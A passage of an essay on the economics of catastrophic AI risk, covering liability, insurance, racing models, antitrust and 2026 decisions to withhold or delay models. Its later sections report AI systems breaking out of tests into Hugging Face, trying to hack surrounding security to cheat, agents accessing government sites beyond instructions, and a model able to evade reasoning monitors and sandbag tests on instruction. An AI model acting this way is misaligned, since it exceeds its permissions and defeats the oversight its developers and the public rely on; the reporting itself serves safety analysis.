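The effect of insurance on safety work is harder to predict. If the insurer can see how careful the company is, it can charge the company less for having better safeguards. If it can't, the company may become less careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm. Shavell worried that an insurer couldn't tell how well a utility trained the operators of its nuclear plant. An AI insurer would have to judge safeguards that the developer itself may not fully understand.

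Shavell also considered other remedies, all imperfect. The government could allow only companies with large assets to do risky work, but that would exclude some small companies that could pay for the harm they were expected to cause. Courts could hold a parent company or other shareholders responsible, which helps if they have money and can control what the company does. Executives might also be more careful if they could go to prison. Direct safety rules can require precautions whatever the company's assets, but their quality depends on what the regulator knows, and a company that obeys them still doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

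### What courts can do about AI

Tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever harmed them, already covers frontier developers in the United States. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. In one of their hypothetical cases, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. The company could have to pay if it failed to take reasonable precautions. This case has looked more plausible since 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face.

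A company can't necessarily defend itself by pointing out that its rivals are just as careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't have one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Courts could similarly treat voluntary AI safety standards as evidence of what a reasonable company would do.

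However, victims still have to trace the harm to a particular company, and they may not even know that AI was involved. Even if they do trace it, some courts may decide that the developer isn't responsible when a criminal misused the model. States have disagreed about whether gun manufacturers are responsible for shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect similar disagreement about AI.

Lawsuits can also take years or even decades, while AI companies release new models every few months. The fear of being sued could discourage a company from investigating its own model, because a written record of the danger would help a plaintiff prove negligence. That would undermine the self-interest argument, which depends on the company knowing the risk.

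Courts are least able to make a company pay for the largest disasters. Judges sometimes limit damages they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate." Even if they didn't, victims could collect only what the company had, and no one could sue if the disaster killed everyone.

### Damages for near-catastrophes

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making companies pay for the largest risks before a disaster happens. When a model does a small amount of harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. The size of the award would reflect the catastrophe the company had risked.

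Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and does $5 million in damage. Experts testify that when the company released the agent, there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would kill a million people. That amounts to 100 expected deaths. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh regulations, so the jury could add about $1 billion to the award.

The award has to be larger if the company could have taken the same risk without a near miss revealing it. In our main example, society expects to lose $20 billion and the company only $5 billion. If there is a 10 percent chance of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit, an award of $150 billion raises the company's expected loss by $15 billion, to the full $20 billion, and the company holds the model back.

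But if that chance is only 1 percent, the award would have to be $1.5 trillion, three times what the company is worth, so the judgment-proof problem returns. Even if the award took everything the company had, the company's expected loss would be only $10 billion. It would therefore go ahead with a release worth $12 billion, although society would still expect to lose $20 billion.

Weil's proposal therefore depends on near misses being fairly common. In a piece for LawAI, a research group, he acknowledges that liability does not work well for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning. For example, a model that helped one patient person make a biological weapon might not cause a smaller accident first.

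A company might also learn to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. For instance, it could train its agents never to touch hospital networks but leave the underlying problem unfixed. Weil agrees that this is a danger, and he would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the best way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. That condition is sensible, but a jury would have to settle a technical question on which AI researchers might disagree.

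In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil argued that juries' estimates don't need to be exact, because companies will expect to pay about the right amount as long as the estimates aren't consistently too high or too low. This is a good answer to the worry about random errors, but it doesn't help with a company that is sure its model is safe, because such a company won't expect to lose in court.

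Weil wants a developer to be "as cautious as I would be if I owned the world." Weil's approach is attractive mainly because the government doesn't need to know how to make AI safe. The company has most of the expertise, and the law gives it a reason to use that expertise or to wait until the science improves.

Van der Merwe and colleagues think regulation should come first, with tort law filling the gaps. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals with the central problem directly, because it makes companies bear the risks they create for others. His case is strong for ordinary accidents. But for a disaster that no company could pay for, his plan, unlike a check before release, relies on warnings that may never come.

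Scholars also disagree about strict liability, which makes people pay for injuries they cause even if they were careful. Weil supports it, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where the rule already applies. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. A company that pays for all the harm it does but receives only part of the benefit may hold back models that society would want.

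### Liability law and insurance in 2026

Weil's proposal would require changes to US law. Courts can currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to the victim's actual losses. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also calls for strict liability, so that victims wouldn't need to prove negligence. Courts or legislatures could make these changes. By February 2026, when Harvard (2026) advertised a talk by Weil, his framework included compulsory insurance that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

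The European Union abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, according to Kierans and colleagues. The EU's AI Act relies more on requirements that apply before harm occurs. In May 2026, Guerreiro and colleagues described the United States as leaning instead toward existing tort law, consumer protection and enforcement after harm occurs. That approach puts a heavy burden on courts in cases where a company's assets are too small to cover the harm.

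Insurers seem reluctant to cover the difference. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from the policies they sell to companies. The warning about insurers in Anthropic's prospectus suggests that this was still a problem in late 2026. In the AXRP interview, Weil put the largest policies at around $10 billion, which would cover half a percent of the harm in our example.

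Governments can step in when private insurance isn't enough, as the United States did with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required American nuclear operators to carry insurance and capped their liability for an accident. Kierans and colleagues describe the cap as the most insurance the industry can get. The arrangement helps victims get paid quickly, but Kierans and colleagues note that limiting liability doesn't limit the harm. A similar law for AI would guarantee some compensation, but a developer deciding whether to release a model would still have little financial reason to care about harm above the cap.

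## What competition does to restraint

The developer in our main example had no rivals, so it could prevent a disaster by holding its model back. A company with rivals gains less from restraint. Its customers may leave for a competitor, and the competitor's model may cause the disaster anyway. A company may therefore take a risk it would refuse if it had no rivals, even if it fears the disaster as much as anyone.

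### The most reckless player

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models this problem as a contest. Several players develop the same risky technology, and each decides how tightly to restrict it. An AI company, for example, might decide how much its model can do without human approval. Looser limits make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that strikes every player. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest limits that any player chooses.

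If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize. Call the looseness of player i's limits xᵢ. With N players, player i wins with probability

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α),

where α describes how much a technological edge matters. Suppose one of two players has limits 10 percent looser than the other's. It wins about 52 percent of the time if α is 1, but about 95 percent of the time if α is 30.

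A player that is stricter than a rival always has a reason to loosen its limits. The rival's limits already determine the risk, so matching them adds no danger and improves the stricter player's chance of winning. All the players therefore have the same limits in any stable outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

From there, anyone who loosens further does add danger. Polborn sets a player's loss in a catastrophe at 1 and calls the value of winning π. If π is 0.1, the player would lose ten times as much in a catastrophe as it would gain by winning. The player with the highest π is the most reckless and has the most to gain from loosening. If that player is content with the shared limits, everyone else is too, but if it isn't, the limits collapse, however cautious the others are. Anthropic's worry that the developers with the weakest protections would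 set the pace is realistic in this model, and a single exception is enough to defeat premise 4 of the self-interest argument.

Polborn's condition is that shared limits x can last only if

[(N − 1) / N²] × απ / (1 + π/N) ≤ ε(x).

Here π belongs to the most reckless player, and the left side measures that player's temptation to loosen its limits. On the right, ε(x) is the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when the limits become 1 percent looser. For example, if loosening the limits by 1 percent cuts the chance from 60 percent to 58.8 percent, a fall of 2 percent, ε is 2. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it covers only small changes and a player might still gain from a large one.

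The left side is απ / (4 + 2π) for two players and 2απ / (9 + 3π) for three. If π is 0.1 and α is 30, these are about 0.71 and 0.65, so two players are more tempted than three.

Polborn also considers a case in which the risk rises in proportion to x. With the same values of π and α, the lowest chance of catastrophe the players can sustain is about 42 percent for two players, 39 percent for three and 21 percent for ten. The players accept these risks even though each fears the catastrophe ten times as much as it wants to win. If a technological edge matters much less, with α at 3, the chance is about 7 percent for two players and 6 percent for three. A lone developer takes no risk, because in this model power is useful only for beating rivals.

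Two rivals are more dangerous than ten because a slight edge is less likely to win the prize when there are more rivals to beat, so each gains less by relaxing its precautions. Adding rivals also doesn't weaken each one's reason to avoid a catastrophe that kills everyone, which is just as bad for each victim however many others die. Air pollution, by contrast, usually gets worse with more polluters because each bears a smaller part of the harm.

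This result holds only if π is at most 1. Polborn considers that a mild assumption, since few people would toss a coin between winning a prize and ending the world. But π can exceed 1 for a company, because it can lose only what it has. If winning were worth $1 trillion to a company that would lose $500 billion in a catastrophe, π would be 2. The left side of the condition would then be 0.25α for two players and about 0.27α for three, so a third rival would make things worse.

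Polborn's percentages also describe the safest stable outcome. There is always another in which every player drops all limits, because a player who alone kept some would be less likely to win and wouldn't make anyone safer.

### When rivals slow down without a rule

Suppose two companies, each worth $500 billion, have both finished a dangerous model. Each release carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would ruin both companies. A company that releases alone earns $4 billion. If both release, they share the customers and earn $1 billion each. A company that holds back while its rival releases loses $6 billion of its existing business. After subtracting the expected loss from disaster, one company's results look like this:

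| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | $0 | −$11 billion |
| **Company releases** | −$1 billion | −$9 billion |

The company should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and release if it expects its rival to release. It is stable for both to hold back or for both to release, but each company is $9 billion better off when both hold back. If releasing alone earned $6 billion instead of $4 billion, each company would release regardless of what its rival did, and both would be worse off than if they had held back.

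*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In its model, each company chooses its speed of development at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing, or going as fast as it can). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between zero and one. There is no risk while the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits at any time.

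When two rival AI companies increase their capabilities at full speed, each company's own progress adds a to its rate of profit growth, and its rival's progress subtracts a smaller amount, b. Each company's profits therefore grow at a rate of a − b. If both slow to a fraction g of that speed to match the pace of safety research, the rate falls to g(a − b).

By pacing together, each company gives up growth of (1 − g)(a − b). A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)a, because the rival's progress still reduces its profits. What happens depends on how these two amounts compare with the rate of disaster from racing:

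- If the rate is below (1 − g)(a − b), the companies race and cannot sustain pacing.
- If it is between the two amounts, either racing or pacing can last.
- If it is above (1 − g)a, pacing can last but a policy of always racing cannot.

For example, suppose a is 16 percent a year, b is 8 percent and safety research moves at half speed. If the rate of disaster while racing is constant, the cutoffs are 4 percent and 8 percent a year. These companies would keep racing despite a 3 percent annual risk of disaster, even though that rate makes a disaster within 23 years more likely than not. The cutoffs would be higher in an industry whose profits grew faster.

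In the middle range, both companies would usually prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. Fudenberg and Koh calculated one case in which the leader considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing first and 0.3448 by racing immediately, so it races. Companies in this position might need only a reason to trust each other. Faster safety research would also help, because companies that keep pace with it would give up less growth.

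"Low risk" here means low compared with what the companies can earn. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, so they would move no slower if a disaster would also kill a million strangers. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if companies counted some of the losses to society. Cooperation can therefore solve the problem that competition creates for the companies and still leave the public facing far more risk than it would choose.

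Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues more pessimistically that greater danger doesn't slow the race at all. In simplified form, suppose disaster has probability q and each company loses D if it happens, whichever deploys its AI first. Going first is worth V₁ − qD and going second is worth V₂ − qD. The difference is V₁ − V₂, so D doesn't affect the decision. Tan calls the conditions under which companies deploy despite expecting to lose by it the "suicide region," and finds that this region grows as D increases.

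Tan differs from Fudenberg and Koh mainly on whether one company's restraint makes disaster less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger for both companies, and its rival may then choose to slow down too. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will keep going. A company with a year's lead is probably closer to Fudenberg and Koh's case, and a company whose rival is about to release an equally dangerous model is closer to Tan's.

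Tan also assumes that the winner takes almost everything. That might be true of an AI that could do all human intellectual work, but it poorly describes a market in which several companies sell similar models. Tan's remedies include sharing the winner's prize and imposing liability. With two companies, however, the liability would have to reach 2D, which no company could pay after a global catastrophe.

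### Secret progress

A company can respond to its rival's speed only if it can see how fast the rival is moving. Frontier developers use new models internally before they release them, so rivals see their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh studied this by adding a fixed delay, L, between building a model and deploying it. In their setup, each company learns about the other's work only at deployment.

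If two companies agree to work at a fraction g of full speed, one can secretly break the agreement and work at full speed until its rival notices. If noticing takes time L, the cheater gains a lead of (1 − g)L, measured in full-speed work. When g is one half and the delay is six months, the lead is three months. The rival can then speed up too, but it may never catch up.

When the rate of disaster is in the middle range, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh assume for this result that the risk never exceeds a certain ceiling. When the rate is high, pacing can survive any delay, but so can racing, partly because Fudenberg and Koh use a looser test of stability in this version of the model.

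Companies could shorten the delay by revealing their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators, such as staff from METR, a group that tests AI models. This would support pacing only if rivals learned what the evaluators saw. A private audit might find dangerous faults, but it wouldn't reassure a competitor who feared falling behind.

Competitors also have reason to distrust warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two AI labs that each have private evidence about danger. If one shares alarming test results, the other may suspect a trick to slow it down, so even compelling evidence can fail to make them act together. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to check it, so a company that is far ahead and sees a new danger first may have the most trouble convincing others.

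### How much difference a common rule could make

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster companies develop AI when they compete than when one rule binds them all. In Gan's scenario, three companies start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time in between the takeoff period. Each company uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

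A catastrophe, here meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, would wipe out all three companies. Slower development gives safety research more time, but a company that arrives late is less likely to win a large commercial prize. The common rule sets the same research share for all three companies, at the level best for them as a group.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
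|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows down | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | Differs by company | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

A company that slows down alone reduces risk by only about 27 percent as much as the common rule would. Its rivals slow down somewhat in response, but they still devote hundreds of times as much of their computing power to capability research as it does. Even the limited common rule, which allows 12 months' delay, reduces risk more than extreme restraint by a single company does.

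To see why companies race, consider what would persuade one to accept another month of delay. Gan adds up the danger over the takeoff period in a measure called cumulative hazard, where 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it reduces this total by at least r, the monthly rate at which companies discount later profits. A racing company requires a reduction of

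Nr + k(N − 1)s,

where N is the number of companies, k describes how much the prize depends on arriving early, and s is the prize's share of the industry's final value.

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent. Each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, so the first term is three times as large, or 0.75 percent. Gan sets s at one half and k at 0.075. That value of k means a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Together, s and k add another 7.5 percent, bringing the total to 8.25 percent. A racing company therefore wants each month of delay to remove about 33 times as much danger as the common rule requires.

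These inputs are assumptions, not measurements of real companies. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose k to produce that result. The model can therefore be used to estimate how much a common rule might achieve if companies raced this hard, but not to predict whether they will.

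The common rule helps less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowered the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, the rule reduced it to 3.8 percent. That is still a large improvement, but it prevents 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. A racing company then wants about 7 times as much safety from a month of delay as the common rule requires, instead of 33 times.

The main cause of the extra risk changes with the scenario too. Gan compared the contest for the prize with the externality, which is that each company ignores most of the danger it adds. The contest accounts for about 65 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule in the 75 percent scenario, but only 44 percent in the 25 percent scenario. These figures are averages because the result depends on which cause Gan removes first.

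If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of k reproduces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe between 5 and 10 percent. Those researchers were not asked to assume a full-speed takeoff, so their answers could understate the risk in this scenario. Still, someone who believes the chance is that low has little reason to rely on Gan's calculations.

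Gan and Polborn disagree about whether more rivals are worse. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Gan assumes that an extra company doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given speed, so each company is responsible for a smaller share of the danger and worries less about it. In Polborn's model, by contrast, a player who chooses the loosest limits is responsible for the whole increase in risk. Breaking up a large AI company or encouraging new ones could therefore make restraint either easier or harder.

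In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each company can still choose its own speed. The accord could still reduce risk if it led companies to do more safety research. But when Gan raised every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing companies increased their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 53.6 percent. A common rule with the same amount of safety work reduced that chance to 4.1 percent.

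That comparison probably exaggerates how far companies would offset the extra safety work. To spend 25 percent on safety and 75 percent on capability, they would have to stop serving customers. Companies in Gan's model are willing to do that because the model leaves out revenue from customers during the race, but a real company needs that revenue to pay for its computers. Gan also doesn't measure how well the audits would work.

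Surprisingly, Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common-rule pace if they all published their capability research immediately, because no company could get ahead and each would bear the full effect of its own research on the shared danger. Publishing research this way differs from releasing a finished model with open weights, since a company could release the weights and still keep its next advance secret. Real companies would delay publication or withhold some results, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. Gan considers only the danger of losing control of AI, so the result doesn't show that it is safe to publish methods that criminals could use.

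### How people behave in a small race

The models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology.

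In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also earned more in that round: 2.4 units if the other player chose Safe and 2 if the other chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

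When the maximum was 90 percent, racing would leave both players much worse off. Over an average race of nine rounds, they would earn about 7 units each on average if both always chose Unsafe, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe. Yet after the first round, players in this group chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, the same rate as when the maximum was 60 percent. When the maximum was 10 percent, the rate was 64 percent.

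Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that a player was much more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so. In one analysis, the odds more than doubled.

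The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and not significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left first-round choices out of the analysis. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. These patterns were found after the fact, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

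The experiment better supports the idea that people copy a rival's risky behavior, although it doesn't prove that the rival's choice caused the response. It also provides little evidence about shared disasters, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. A person who might lose a few pounds in a 20-minute game may behave very differently from a board of directors with lawyers and a safety team.

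In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game. The models followed quite different strategies, and a model that remembered the rules could still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected earnings. We therefore can't yet learn much from simulated players about how people would act.

### Can rivals lawfully agree to slow down?

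If one company can't achieve much alone, rivals could agree on a limit, but antitrust law, which protects competition, restricts what they may agree on. For example, one baker can decide to close on Sundays, but if all the bakers in town agree to do so, their customers may have grounds to sue.

In a 2026 essay, the Anthropic Institute raised the possibility of a coordinated pause in AI development. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. In a September 12 essay, Dario Amodei urged companies to cooperate on pacing. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks and said it would help if the government could mediate "or at least enable" them.

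The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals the same day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work does not need to wait for a waiver. That is true of work a company can do alone, such as testing its models or improving its safeguards, but less true of pacing, because a company that slows down by itself may lose customers without greatly reducing the danger.

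Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The subscribers argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They cited the public statements of September 12 and a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

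The subscribers complain that the companies are trying to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability," though they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They argue that a competitive market allows for responsibility. The models of racing give reason to doubt this, since competition can push companies into risks that all of them would prefer to avoid. But the subscribers' worry about private agreements is reasonable, because companies could call an agreement a safety measure and use it to protect their profits from competition.

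Pacing may not harm customers overall. Gan points out that a common rule would make customers wait longer for better models but leave more computing power to serve them with existing ones. Gan also notes that US guidance allows some joint research and standard-setting under the "rule of reason," which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Safety standards are easier to defend under this rule than agreements on prices or output. A limit on research speed is harder to classify, because it might reduce a serious danger but would also delay the products that companies compete to sell.

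Regulators could reduce this uncertainty without exempting AI companies from antitrust law by issuing guidance on which safety information companies may share. The guidance would be most useful for exchanging test results or agreeing on how to measure danger. It might not protect companies that agreed to delay their models.

Companies can also ask the government to set a common limit. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), even the subscribers who sued don't object to AI companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency for regulation.

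## What companies have done with models they thought dangerous

Frontier developers have held back AI models several times since 2019, usually for weeks or months, although the models of racing suggest that a company with close rivals will struggle to do so. These decisions are the most direct evidence on premise 3 of the self-interest argument, that a company will act on the danger it foresees.

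In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Over the next nine months OpenAI published larger and larger versions while watching for misuse, and found no strong evidence of it. In August two recent graduates trained a similar model with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2 in November.

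OpenAI lost little revenue by the delay, because it had no AI product to sell at the time. Critics called the announcement a publicity stunt. GPT-2 does look harmless by today's standards, but OpenAI couldn't be sure of that beforehand, and releasing the model in stages let it easily correct its overestimate of the danger. Outsiders needed only six months to produce their copy, which shows how briefly one company's restraint can keep a model from spreading.

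### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was far more capable. Just Security wrote that it could reportedly find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers don't know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it. Some of the flaws Mythos found were decades old and had survived extensive review, according to ARI.

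Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to hack. Its chief science officer said hacking was just one of many areas in which the model surpassed its predecessors. Other developers might therefore reach the same capability by improving their models in general, whether or not they meant to.

Anthropic kept the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave dozens of organizations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and Cisco, a chance to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in April, a criminal who gets an equally capable model in August can't use that flaw against anyone who has installed the repair.

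Glasswing's visible cost was the $100 million Anthropic committed to helping its partners. Anthropic also gave up whatever other customers would have paid for Mythos, which outsiders can't easily estimate. But it gained a good deal of attention and showed the model to some of the largest companies in the world. The decision therefore supports premise 3, though the net cost to Anthropic may have been small.

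Some people suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but thought the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The jump in exploitation supports Anthropic's caution, since attackers need working exploits. But a model seven months ahead of the trend in April would be ordinary by about November, so the caution could give the partners only until then to make their repairs.

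Restricted access didn't keep everyone else out, either. The unauthorized users who reportedly reached Mythos within weeks also got into other Anthropic models. Any model shared among many partners has this problem. If 50 organizations each had a 1 percent chance of letting an outsider in during a given month, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40 percent.

On June 9, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic ended the restriction because it believed that its safeguards were now good enough, not because it had concluded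 that the capability was harmless. The government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the model for part of June.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August. Its framework has two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI says it won't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model during development too. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a goal.

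On August 7 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for an upcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and it continued testing.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI therefore wrote a new test using 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. During this test, Astra found two zero-days (flaws the developer doesn't yet know about) and used them in an attack. In another test, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a single file.

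By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model for general use two days later, 27 days after its first warning. But it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI's release of Astra resembles Anthropic's release of Fable 5 more than its handling of Mythos. Both companies sold a very capable model to the public and relied on safeguards to block its most dangerous uses. However, Anthropic first gave defenders about two months with Mythos, while OpenAI went from its first warning to general release in less than a month. OpenAI could fairly reply that Fable 5 was already on sale, so holding Astra back would have protected people less than holding Mythos back did.

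The decision depended heavily on how good the safeguards were. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about an 83 percent chance of getting at least one past the refusals. The attacker would also have to get past classifiers and monitoring, and OpenAI might notice the failed attempts.

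OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems on its own initiative, as other OpenAI models had done to Hugging Face. It gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks and left them a tempting way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never tried it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) included a less encouraging result. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra did this without instructions, and found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. Still, good test results are less convincing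 when a model can manipulate them.

OpenAI slowed its own research as a precaution. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In its August account of pacing, OpenAI said that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." It also estimated that monitoring needed about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored, or about 200 extra chips for every 1,000 running a model.

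### The pauses and delays of autumn 2026

Three days after the Astra release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two weeks later, OpenAI stopped training again.

OpenAI's second pause ran from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. It followed the discovery that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that the pause was the company's second in three months. OpenAI had tightened its security after the first, so the new incident suggests that it had misjudged how much security it needed.

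During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI later resumed training without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that this version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Persistence is useful when a web page fails to load, but not when a security control is deliberately blocking the agent.

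OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited about seven weeks for an improved model. They could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so OpenAI probably lost fewer sales to the delay. The decision is particularly relevant to premise 3 because OpenAI gave up an early release over a fault that customers might not have noticed for some time.

In mid-August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip," since OpenAI was the one slowing down. But by November, Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could provide, so it postponed pre-training from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and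 to improve its alignment work.

Dario Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival that kept going, the delay would halve its lead. He also said that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was still in effect in early December, so nobody could yet say what would end it.

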